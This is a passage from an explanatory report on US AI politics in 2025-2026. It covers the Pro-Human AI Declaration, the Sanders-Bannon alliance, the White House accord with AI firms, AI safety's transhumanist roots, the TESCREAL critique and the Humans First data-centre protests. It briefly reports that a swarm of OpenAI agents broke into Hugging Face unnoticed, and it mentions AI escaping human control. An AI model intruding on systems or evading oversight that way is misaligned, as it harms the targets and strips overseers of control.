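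The declaration commits its signatories to little. Mustafa Suleyman, another signatory, is a senior AI executive at Microsoft, which had made the moratorium on state AI laws a top priority in 2025. He could endorse all 33 principles without Microsoft changing anything, because nobody checks whether signatories follow them.

A second poll accompanied the declaration. In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between two descriptions of AI's future. In the first, AI serves people, strong protections cover children and privacy, and companies answer for the harm they do. In the second, progress moves fast, government avoids heavy rules and markets decide what works. Voters preferred the first by 80 per cent to 10, with support from 89 per cent of Harris voters and a lead of 73 per cent to 14 among Trump voters. The second description left out common arguments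 for moving fast, such as curing diseases and staying ahead of China. A fairer wording might have produced a smaller majority, but it probably would not have erased the lead among Trump voters.

### The Washington conference

The institute held its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026, when people inside the industry were also warning about AI. Early that month, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had announced his resignation and raised concerns about increasingly capable AI systems. On the weekend before the assembly, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development of the most advanced models.

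Amodei gave two main reasons in his essay, according to *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026): AI was becoming better at improving itself, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and no one at OpenAI noticed at first. He promised to rein in Anthropic's development and urged lawmakers to require transparency and encourage outside audits. Altman and Musk, both bitter rivals of Amodei, quickly endorsed the essay.

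Trump rejected the idea on the Monday. In a post quoted by WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), he called the prospect of AI taking over the world "a HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail needed "is a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also argued that AI was important to the economy and America's lead over China. A president's intelligence is a poor substitute for inspection, because even a very intelligent president could not act on a danger that nobody had reported to him.

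Nearly 300 people attended the assembly the next day, including religious leaders, the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and parents whose children had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. Sanders said that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs and escape human control. He said Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties and called the president's ignorance of the subject "truly embarrassing". He welcomed the companies' promises to slow down but thought them insufficient.

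Bannon spoke next and praised Sanders for "a great job of summarizing the risk". He acknowledged that they had quite different opinions of Trump but said they were trying to rise above partisanship. "We're not doomers", he told the audience, "but we aren't gonna give these guys carte blanche." That week he also broke with the president on AI in an NPR interview, saying, "This is one we're going to have to disagree on." He limited the disagreement to AI, and a broadcaster with an audience of committed Trump supporters probably could not go further.

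Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump offered his own remedy by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) sets out its four layers: controls on what models can do, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. Trump said the accord was "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), but it has no legal force and gives nobody the power to enforce it. The document says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

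David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said the accord made new legislation unnecessary, according to CBN's *Tech Leaders Agree to 'Self-Police' AI*. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". She had backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly. The accord includes outside audits, which Amodei had asked for, but each company chooses its own auditor. Its four layers do not cover harms to jobs or children, which were the reason many of the assembly's speakers came to Washington.

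### The "moat" charge

Sanders and Bannon drew different conclusions from the companies' warnings. Sanders took them at face value and argued that if company leaders admit they are losing control, society should not let them continue. Bannon suspected that the warnings were a business strategy, which he described to NPR as a "moat" against smaller competitors. He told the assembly that the companies wanted to "socialize all the risk with the American people" and "keep all the upside".

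The suspicion fits some of the companies' requests better than others. Mandatory outside audits could well keep newcomers out unless Congress exempted small developers. Doug Fiefia's Utah bill exempted them from its heaviest duties. If the largest labs lobbied against such an exemption in Congress, Bannon would have good evidence for his charge.

Slowing down is a much stranger way to keep competitors out. A company that holds back its best models gives its rivals time to catch up, unless they slow down too. A joint slowdown could freeze the leading companies in their present positions, and Altman and Musk's quick agreement is compatible with such a plan, though equally compatible with all three men being frightened. Amodei's promise to begin with his own company counts somewhat against Bannon's reading, because that part of the proposal could cost Anthropic money before anyone else has to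 act.

The accord gave the companies no protection from competitors, who can ignore it. If the companies wanted regulation mainly to keep competitors out, they got very little from the White House. A populist might worry more that the companies will use the accord to argue against binding rules, as Sacks already has.

### What the partners want

Bannon and Sanders agree that a few rich men should not decide the future of AI alone. Their positions on five practical questions are harder to reconcile, and the institute's two texts leave several of them open.

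| | Sanders | Bannon | The statement and the declaration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban or pause | Permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI | No halt to American development, though he signed the conditional ban | Ban on superintelligence until both conditions are met |
| Who acts | Congress, and Trump by treaty | The president first, Congress later | Unspecified |
| China | Treaty with Xi Jinping | No chips, technology or jobs in American labs for Chinese nationals | Not mentioned |
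| Public ownership | Not among his reported demands | Not among his reported demands | Benefits shared broadly, no bailouts |
| Which harms come first | Lost jobs and loss of control | Power of "the oligarchs", and China | Loss of human control heads the list |

Sanders and Bannon disagree most about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a joint pause when Xi visited Washington later that month. Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Bannon wanted to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem" of AI from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home. A treaty needs Beijing's cooperation, which a government that has just expelled Chinese engineers would struggle to get. A possible compromise would be for Washington to threaten to cut off chips unless China agrees to a pause, but neither man proposed it.

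Geoffrey Miller, who argued at NatCon that the two countries could both stop, is closer to Sanders than to Bannon on China, so the division is not simply between left and right. Speaker Johnson objected to the premise that Sanders and Bannon shared, telling reporters that a moratorium on AI development would mean that "we will lose the race".

Bannon argued that legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while", and *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports his conclusion that "this is going to have to be executive action". He was right about the timetable, since the House was about to leave until after the elections. But he had agreed in the declaration that decisions about AI's role in society need democratic support and must not come by "unilateral corporate or government decree". An executive order is a fairly clear example of a government decree. He could reply that the order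 would only fill the gap until Congress acts, and that an elected president has democratic support of a kind.

The coalition has mostly avoided the question of public ownership. Bannon complains that the public carries the risk while the companies keep the profit. Government could address this by refusing to rescue the companies or by taking a share of them. The declaration includes only the refusal to rescue them, which libertarians and socialists can both accept. Taking a share would split the coalition, although Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill would have officials consider nationalisation.

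The order in which legislators address harms matters because their time is limited. At the assembly, Shepard and Birnbaum heard speakers warn about suicides, bias against women, automated weapons and superintelligence. The speakers could applaud one another without giving anything up, but Congress would need a separate law for almost every item, and the accounts of bereaved parents make a bill on chatbots much easier to pass than one on superintelligence. A safety researcher could work hard for the coalition and see Congress pass only the laws her partners cared about.

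### From a sentence to a bill

To turn the October sentence into a law, Congress would first need to define superintelligence. The institute's statement describes it as outperforming all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", but its announcement uses the phrase "most cognitive tasks". A machine that surpassed everyone at science and programming but not at humor might meet the second definition and fail the first. Trump has made the word even less useful by ordering federal agencies to replace the general term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

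A law against superintelligence comes too late if it applies only once somebody has built one, so it has to prohibit an earlier step. One signatory who commented on Mowshowitz's post wanted to prohibit human-level AI as well, arguing that adding hardware would soon make such a system superhuman. Another commenter agreed with the aim but doubted that enough people would sign. A ban that applies early enough to work may therefore lose the support of much of the coalition.

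The two conditions for lifting the ban also leave open which scientists count towards a consensus and whether "buy-in" means a poll, a referendum or a vote in Congress. CNA's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* described the ban as lasting until the public "demands" the technology, a much higher standard than consent. Sanders's ban would avoid these questions because it has no end date, but Russell, who said he was asking only for safety measures, might not support it.

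Dean Ball, who had left the White House by then, made the strongest criticism of this kind. He argued that any workable version of the statement "would not feel nice to sign". In his view, without worldwide coordination someone would build superintelligence as soon as it became possible, and a global body strong enough to stop them might itself be dangerous. He also did not see how existing research could continue under a rule that forbids building something until it is proven safe. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had said "we shouldn't do this ever".

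Mowshowitz also reports the replies. The writer Scott Alexander argued that people can declare a shared aim before choosing a method, because everyone then learns how many others share the aim. Tegmark compared the statement to early calls to ban child labour, whose supporters had not yet defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to carry out.

Tegmark's comparison with child labor reform justifies signing the one-sentence statement, but it also shows that the partners lack a middle ground on some policies. Reformers who disagreed about whether children should start work at nine or at twelve could settle on ten, but Sanders and Bannon can't compromise between a treaty with China and an embargo. A bill is much more plausible on testing, audits and liability, where the partners differ mostly in degree.

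### Arguments for and against the alliance

Supporters of these appeals value their breadth. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the October signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, explained why that might matter to a company. He remembered colleagues saying that OpenAI had to sell the public on AGI, or people would be angry and "not let us build it". If he remembers correctly, visible opposition from many sides constrains a company even without legislative text.

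A broad range of signatories may also help safety advocates get a hearing among Republicans. Turning Point USA, the conservative youth organisation, carried news of the October statement on its website. It probably would not have carried an appeal from computer scientists alone. On 9 March 2026, five days after the declaration, the institute announced that Governor Ron DeSantis had directed Florida agencies to work with it on a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI. This is the institute's most concrete example of access to Republicans. But the work concerns companion chatbots, which worried DeSantis anyway, and there is no evidence that Bannon's signature helped bring it about.

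Critics think the agreement is too shallow to justify its drawbacks. Ball prefers practical work that improves outcomes incrementally. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House AI adviser, dismissed the statement as a "Stop AI" letter. That description was inaccurate, but it could still last. Mowshowitz, who defends the 2025 statement, regrets having welcomed the institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause. He says opponents have used it for years "as a club" against anyone who worries about advanced AI, including people who never wanted a pause.

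Bannon also poses a different reputational risk. At the institute's conference, he said of Chinese nationals in American labs, "Kick them out." Safety advocates who hope for cooperation with Chinese scientists now have to explain why he was on their stage, even though inviting him did not commit the institute to that view. The institute can answer that Sanders argued for a treaty from the same stage a few minutes earlier, and that a coalition that excluded everyone with an objectionable policy would include hardly any politicians.

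Bannon's listeners might also object to his partners. Musk, whom *War Room* has attacked for years as a transhumanist, was an early supporter of the institute, according to CNA.

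## The AI safety movement's own transhumanist roots

The AI safety movement's transhumanist roots are a much bigger embarrassment than Musk's early support for the Future of Life Institute. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did as much as anyone to establish the study of superintelligence's dangers, were both committed transhumanists, and their hopes for the technology led them to study its dangers. If transhumanism is as hostile to ordinary people as Hawley believes, he ought to distrust some of the people whose ideas went into his testing bill.

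### From the Extropians to the Singularity Institute

Max More and Tom Morrow launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They coined "extropy" as an opposite of entropy, and their principles included "boundless expansion", "self-transformation" and, at first, a libertarian belief in "spontaneous order". *A History of Transhumanist Thought* suggests that the institute's email list mattered more than its conferences, because many people first came across transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg, who both later wrote about the future of AI, were regulars in these circles.

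In November 1996, when he was 17, Yudkowsky wrote to the list to announce two web pages that he thought would interest "all humans on the planet Earth" (Yudkowsky, 1996, *Sites*). One was a practical guide to enhancing human intelligence with existing technology. The other was about the singularity, the point at which minds smarter than ours make the future impossible to predict, and offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" In another message to the list, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalled that when he read a sentence by Vernor Vinge, he realized how he would spend the rest of his life.

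He soon wrote *The Plan to Singularity*, in which he claimed to be the first to try to sketch a complete path to the singularity and asked readers to help. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, he defined a Singularitarian as a "friend of the Singularity". In July 2000, he helped create the Singularity Institute to build the AI that would bring about the singularity.

Eliezer Yudkowsky at first assumed that AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous. By 2001 he had given up that assumption, but he kept his plan to build a superintelligence and still wanted the institute to start programming as soon as it had the money. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he later accused his younger self of conceding ground bit by bit, never admitting a mistake, and finding new reasons to do what he had wanted to do anyway. He eventually concluded that a superintelligence built with anything like present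 methods would kill everyone. The institute, which was founded to build superintelligence and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns against building it.

Yudkowsky's warnings are hard to dismiss as a sales pitch, since he abandoned a goal he had meant to devote his life to. But warnings can also backfire. Altman has said that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026).

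### What Bostrom wanted to protect

Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who spent most of his career at Oxford, founded the World Transhumanist Association with the British philosopher David Pearce in 1998. They wanted a more academic transhumanism, without the "cultishness" that critics saw in some earlier gatherings. The association later became Humanity+, which staged the debate with Joe Allen.

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) called human nature "a half-baked beginning" and hoped that people would eventually become posthuman. He named safety, technological progress and wide access as the conditions for this. He put safety first because it meant avoiding "existential risk", a disaster that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His reason for this priority was transhumanist, since an extinct species can never become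 posthuman.

Many safety advocates still use the term "existential risk", but few populists would accept everything the definition implies. If humanity's potential includes becoming posthuman, a world that outlawed human enhancement forever might count as an existential catastrophe, even if everyone in it were healthy, free and devout, whereas Hawley would probably consider that world a success.

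However, Bostrom and Hawley both oppose replacing living people. Bostrom imagines someone painlessly killing the whole human population and putting six billion very similar people in its place, and he condemns this because "human beings are not disposable". He also wants everybody to have the opportunity to become posthuman, and says it would be worse if only "a tiny elite" had it. Hawley's premise that transhumanism by nature despises ordinary people therefore doesn't hold for one of its most influential authors. But Bostrom also allows that we might prefer future people to be posthuman if their lives would be more worthwhile, so his objection to replacement covers everyone now alive but not the human species in its present form.

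In *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, he answered Leon Kass, a conservative bioethicist who had appealed to nature as a moral guide some twenty years before Hawley's speech. He pointed out that human nature is also a source of disease, murder and genocide, and argued that people may reform their natures according to "humane values and personal aspirations". This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that whatever is natural is good, but it doesn't answer Hawley's more practical worry that billionaires will buy the improvements and leave everyone else behind.

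### Agreeing on a ban but not on its purpose

Some of today's safety advocates still want a transhuman future and oppose only a reckless route to it. Others want humans as they are now to remain in charge. It is unclear how many belong to each group, because someone can work on AI safety for years without having to choose. The writer Ozy Brennan says in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that it is not unusual for effective altruists to accept the arguments about AI risk but not transhumanism.

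The head of Yudkowsky's institute signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, even though its preamble warns against altering humanity. A transhumanist could sign in good faith by reading the preamble as a warning only against changes that people have not chosen for themselves. Joe Allen, who also signed, would object to many changes that people do choose.

A transhumanist and Hawley could both support a congressional ban on superintelligence until scientists could show it was safe, but the transhumanist would see a loss in waiting that Hawley would not. Bostrom argued for moving quickly because 150,000 people die every day. At that rate, a year's delay would mean about 55 million preventable deaths, assuming, very optimistically, that a safe superintelligence would end death at once. With about 8 billion people alive, a further year's wait is worthwhile by this reckoning only if it lowers the chance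 of human extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

A transhumanist who thinks the danger is very high would accept the delay. But as research made AI safer, each extra year would reduce the risk by less, and eventually the transhumanist would want to lift the ban. Someone who also counts the lives of future generations would wait much longer. Hawley thinks dignity depends on human limits, including death, so he would have little reason to lift the ban even once AI was safer.

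They would also disagree about what to do in the meantime. A transhumanist might use the time to make people more intelligent, hoping they could then work out how to control AI. Hawley would see this as the beginning of the genetic caste system he fears. So far the partners have avoided the argument because none of their proposals covers enhancement.

### The critique from the left

Critics on the left have studied the same history. Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 and published a paper on it in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope that humans will merge with technology and spread through space. Rationalism here means the community that formed around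 LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to help people reason better. Longtermists consider improving the long-term future a key moral priority.

Torres used to be a transhumanist. They told Religion News Service that after they left the evangelical faith of their childhood, transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". Shyam Sankar used a similar phrase at NatCon.

Gebru and Torres trace the ideals behind the race to build AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises their paper as arguing that eugenicists' racism, class prejudice and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. The summary adds that the movement's systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while the language of "safety" helps their makers evade accountability. On this view, the safety movement is part of the problem. Torres's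 Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* recounts how people who wanted to reach utopia through AGI began to fear, as it came closer, that it might destroy them. In Torres's account, "doomers", who expect AI to kill us, and accelerationists want the same utopia but disagree about the odds of reaching it.

The paper also makes an engineering argument that doesn't depend on anyone's ideology. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) explains that developers cannot make a system safe if its uses are undefined. An engineer can test a bridge against the loads it will carry, but nobody can list everything people will do with a machine meant for every task. Gebru and Torres therefore want developers to build systems with a well-defined purpose and scope. Tests for particular dangers, such as those in Hawley's bill, only partly answer this objection, because a model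 that passes them might still fail at something nobody thought to test.

The critiques from left and right both connect transhumanism with Huxley and eugenics, describe it as a substitute religion, and accuse it of serving an elite. They differ in what they want to defend. Gebru and Torres condemn eugenics because it ranked people by race, class and disability. Hawley also rejects such rankings, but he believes that God gave people a nature they should not try to escape. Brennan quotes Torres calling for humility towards nature and lower birth rates, but few speakers at NatCon would have supported lower birth rates.

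Their remedies differ too. Bannon wants to expel Chinese nationals from American AI companies, which Gebru and Torres would probably see as the xenophobia they accuse the industry of inheriting. Hawley would have officials test the largest general models, while Gebru and Torres would prefer that nobody build them. Their positions are closest on liability, because a law that makes developers pay for unexpected behaviour, as the AI LEAD Act would, gives developers a reason to build narrower systems.

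### Guilt by association

Brennan accepts that Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen share some unusual assumptions, such as that human minds are not special and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan writes that a medieval peasant would see similar common ground between Republicans and Democrats, who both believe in voting and free speech but are still separate parties. Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these unusual beliefs as holding all of them.

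The differences within the group are large. Brennan told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make everyone immortal. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, called the TESCREAL thesis "highly polemical" and said it ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that what counts as polemic depends on the reader, and that people have good reason to be upset about such a powerful and dangerous movement.

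Torres also argues that even the best outcome of the AGI race would eliminate our species, and describes transhumanists such as Yudkowsky as favouring extinction. Brennan finds this absurd, and calls Yudkowsky "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met". They disagree about personal identity. If a digital copy with Brennan's memories and personality is still Brennan, nobody has died. Bostrom concedes that some posthuman beings might be too different from us to be the same people. Torres's worry about the most radical changes is therefore reasonable, but it is misleading to say that Yudkowsky favours extinction when he is trying to keep everybody alive.

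Both critiques are open to the charge of guilt by association. A warning can be true whether or not the first person to give it was a transhumanist. The danger posed by the agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, did not depend on Yudkowsky's transhumanist background. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to fear AI after careers in mainstream computer science.

This history bears on whether to trust safety advocates with power. If Congress let a panel of scientists decide when superintelligence was safe enough to build, voters could fairly ask whether the panel's members hoped to become posthuman. But current ties matter more than old emails. Religion News Service reports that many of Anthropic's founders and some of its early backers had links to effective altruism. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the effective altruist funder Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president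 and joined the company in 2025. Whatever their views on uploading minds, employees and investors have a financial reason to decide that their own company can be trusted with the technology.

Gleiberman, another critic, goes further and describes effective altruism as a project whose main aim, in practice, is to steer policy on AI and biotechnology. In Gleiberman's account, its founders belonged to an online subculture that formed around Yudkowsky, Bostrom and other transhumanists in the mid-2000s. The connection is real, but Brennan points out that the movement's large funders also spend money on helping people now alive, which is hard to reconcile with Gleiberman's claim about the main aim.

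### Allies, cultists or lobbyists

Populists welcome safety researchers' support but don't seem to like the researchers much. Blaze Media joked that when the Vatican and Silicon Valley's "atheist, polyamorous" rationalists worry about the same thing, it must be important. The joke depends on readers finding the rationalists strange. Bannon told NatCon that he did not want people in Silicon Valley making decisions for Americans, and he doubted their loyalty to the United States. He was attacking the industry, but many safety researchers live in the same place and move in the same circles.

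Geoffrey Miller belongs to both camps. He has taught a university course on effective altruism and writes on the movement's forum, yet at NatCon he used "transhumanists" as an insult, a word that also described some of his allies. After the conference, a commenter on the same forum urged effective altruists to use "the language and values that appeal to conservatives". That might get conservatives to listen, but a transhumanist who talked to Hawley's supporters about the sanctity of human nature would be misleading them.

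The tech right is openly hostile to the safety movement. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco, injuring nobody. The 20-year-old suspect, whose family and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness, had called himself an "AI safetyist" and named Yudkowsky as an influence. Safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack, but Andreessen wrote the same day that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" bear responsibility for their followers' violence. By that standard, Andreessen would be responsible for anyone who attacked a safety researcher, since his own manifesto says that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder.

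In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, instead accused Anthropic of pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and wanted companies to be open about what they were building (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups.

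Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Amodei had rebutted the charge and cited Vice President JD Vance in support. Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and major Democratic donor, also defended Anthropic, though his support probably impressed few Republicans.

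Sacks's claim about the states is clearly exaggerated, since many of their AI bills dealt with subjects such as deepfakes and children's safety, and one company cannot be behind most of those bills. The California safety law that Anthropic endorsed that September also reserves its strictest requirements for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so it is poorly suited to hurting start-ups. But Sacks did not need to show that Clark's fear was fake, because a company can sincerely believe in a danger and still prefer the rules that suit it best.

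Bannon's complaint that the companies want a "moat" is almost the same as Sacks's, although the two men were on opposite sides of the fight over state laws. Sacks concluded that government should regulate less, while Bannon wants a regulator too strong for the companies to control, as do many safety advocates.

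## Humans First, a conservative protest group with AI safety origins

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that does technical and policy research, helped to build Humans First, whereas most safety groups that wanted help from conservatives asked them for signatures. Two of the Center's employees set up the group in January 2026 as a movement for people of any party. By the end of April it was a conservative group chaired by Amy Kremer, who had helped to organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Its opponents call it astroturf, meaning a campaign that an interest group organises or funds but presents as a spontaneous popular movement.

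### From two coalitions to one

The name probably came from Joe Allen, who was summing up his views as "Humans First" by May 2025. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that he began talks that summer with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety. Allen never believed that AI would bring collective ruin, but he thought the warnings could support a social movement even if exaggerated.

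Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group in California. Staff at the centre asked others in the field who could lead the group's conservative half. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, suggested Kremer. She had organised some of the first protests of the Tea Party, the anti-tax movement of 2009, and led its national bus tours. She later founded several groups that supported Trump and helped get the permit for the January 6 rally, though she took no part in the attack on the Capitol. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris, led the progressive half.

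Humans First held nine town halls in its first weeks, starting in Florida, where it backed Governor DeSantis's AI bill. Spitfire News described one in a Manhattan church hall in March, where the audience seemed to lean left. The organisers asked politicians to refuse money from 11 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and from those companies' largest investors. They also suggested that AI could surpass human intelligence and kill everyone.

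During that meeting, David Sacks shared *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an essay in The Dossier by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel. The essay called the safety movement's agenda "a censorship power play dressed up in safety language". Sacks's post had more than 21 million views, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, and Musk called the essay "troubling".

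A month later the bipartisan experiment ended. Kremer became chair, and the group announced in a press release quoted by The Dossier that its progressive staff would "spin out into their own organization". In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer called the original plan "a great idea" that could not work in practice because the left and right use different words and organise differently. That explanation is believable, but in Transformer's view the attacks from the right also played a large part, since the critics included men with access to Trump.

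Allen, who had wanted a movement outside both parties, left because of the split. McCoy helped set up the progressive organisation and then left too. That organisation was still not fully separate in August. Kremer took on six advisers and staff, many of them from Trump's campaigns. Her Texas director, Cathy Latham, had signed an alternate certificate stating that Trump won Georgia in 2020.

### The day of protest and the bus tour

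The group's first large project under Kremer was the May 2026 open letter on government testing of AI models, which Bannon signed. In June it announced simultaneous protests against data centres in more than a dozen cities, according to The Daily Wire. By 18 July it counted 142 protests in 42 states. The Arizona Daily Star reported that Texas had the most, with 18, followed by Georgia with 11 and California with eight.

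The organisers wanted openness about planned projects, protection for local resources and health, well-paid union jobs, and a way to hold developers to their promises. Kremer and some of the others opposed a moratorium like New York's on new data centres. The industry's lobbying group, the Data Center Coalition, replied that it was working with residents and officials to make sure data centres "strengthen, not strain" the places where companies build them.

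In August Kremer announced a bus tour called the "Data Center Revolt". She argued that residents were subsidising wealthy corporations without having a say, according to Parks (2026) in *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt'*. The tour ended in San Francisco around the start of October. By then the bus had covered more than 8,000 miles in five weeks and made over 35 stops, according to *قواعد ترامب تصطدم بعمالقة التقنية وتناهض «الذكاء الفائق»*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The bus stopped outside the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia.

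The group also put forward a 13-point charter. Its main themes are citizens' rights, local control over where companies build, and opposition to using data centres for unconstitutional surveillance. Kylie Jane Kremer, a senior adviser to the group, said it was not against AI or technology as such and wanted towns that host data centres to benefit from them.

### Who paid

Humans First's link to the Center for AI Safety is well documented. In July, *The hidden left-wing network powering a ‘conservative’ rebellion* (Schmad, 2026) reported that Fox News Digital had reviewed the group's incorporation records and found the centre's staff in them. Fox calls them the group's "initial employees" in a passage quoted by Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion* (2026). Signing a company's founding papers doesn't make someone its employee, but people from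 the centre created the group, whatever their exact role. A New York Times article carried by the Miami Herald also says that Humans First was "spun out" of the centre.

Jeremy Ornstein, an organiser, told NBC News in March that the centre had "incubated" Humans First and lent it start-up money, which the group would repay from donations. An organiser at the Manhattan meeting also told Spitfire News about the incubation when asked. So the organisers weren't hiding the connection from reporters, although The Dossier fairly complained that the group's website left out its founders.

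By August Humans First had not repaid the loan. Kremer told Transformer that she planned to raise the money over the next several months, but would not say how much the loan was for. The group did not answer a question about other funders. The loan's amount and terms matter because it would effectively be a donation if the lender never collected it.

Critics trace the money further back, to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a large Democratic donor. His effective altruist foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had given the centre more than $10.5 million by early 2024. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that Moskovitz had not donated to the centre for several years and that Humans First had taken no money from him. Even if both statements are true, his past grants could have helped the centre afford the loan, but nobody has shown that they did. Transformer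 discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, which is a reason to read its account with some care, though it did report the unpaid loan and Kremer's refusal to give the amount.

The Center for AI Safety denied that effective altruists had used it to secretly plant conservatives in the group. It wrote that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better", according to NBC News. This addresses the charge about effective altruism but not the one about the centre's own role. Its policy lead, Jason Hausenloy, speaking for himself, said that Humans First shared the centre's mission. Kremer, the group's chair, said she hadn't known what effective altruism was until a few months earlier. That may well be true, but she could still depend on money whose source she knows little about.

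The accusers are less independent of each other than they look. Schachtel, who wrote the first essay, is also a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, an advocacy group that promotes Trump's AI agenda. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, heads the group, and Sacks publicly welcomed its launch. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* reports that the group claimed to have $100 million to spend and does not have to name its donors. Schachtel's employer thus withholds the same kind of information that he faults Humans First for concealing. Other reporters have confirmed his claims about the centre's staff, but he wrongly treats the Pro-Human AI Declaration as the founding document of Humans First, when it came from the Future of Life Institute.

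### Who turned up

Fox's second finding was about the local organisers. Its summary, reproduced in Instapundit's *ASTROTURF ALL THE WAY DOWN*, lists a chapter of the Illinois Green Party, a Georgia group founded to resist Trump's agenda, a Democratic candidate for a state legislature, and a featured speaker from the Party for Socialism and Liberation. In Gilroy, California, protesters carried signs against ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. Before the protests, Humans First had told Axios that anyone was welcome, though its main aim was to rally conservatives (*Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers*, 2026).

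These details seriously weaken the claim that this was a conservative uprising, but they are also evidence against the charge of astroturfing. An interest group that fakes a movement supplies the people or the script, while these organisers already had their own causes, some of which Kremer would detest. Alexandria Keating-Sofiakis, a congressional candidate affiliated with the Illinois Green Party who organised a protest near Chicago, called data centres a "cross-partisan problem". A front group run by political professionals would be unlikely to pick local leaders who so obviously contradicted its branding. Humans First probably let almost anyone sign up without vetting them.

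It worked this way in Kenilworth, New Jersey, where residents were already opposing a data centre planned by CoreWeave. Renee Spaziani, who helped organise the protest there, told Transformer she had learned only that day about Kremer's part in January 6. The protesters included Democrats, Republicans and people who disliked both parties, and most knew little about Humans First beyond its name. Spaziani said she had joined after seeing a Facebook advertisement, but Transformer found no record that Humans First had paid for one.

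The crowds were small. About a dozen people protested in Atlanta and about a dozen in Tyler, Texas. About 50 turned out in California's Imperial County, in temperatures above 100 degrees Fahrenheit, and more than 30 in Kenilworth, despite wildfire smoke and flooding. *On the Ground at the “National” Day of Protests Against Data Centers*, a hostile eyewitness account by Steidler, reports 12 to 15 people at the peak in Charles Town, West Virginia, nearly all of them elderly, including one in a T-shirt for a Democratic candidate.

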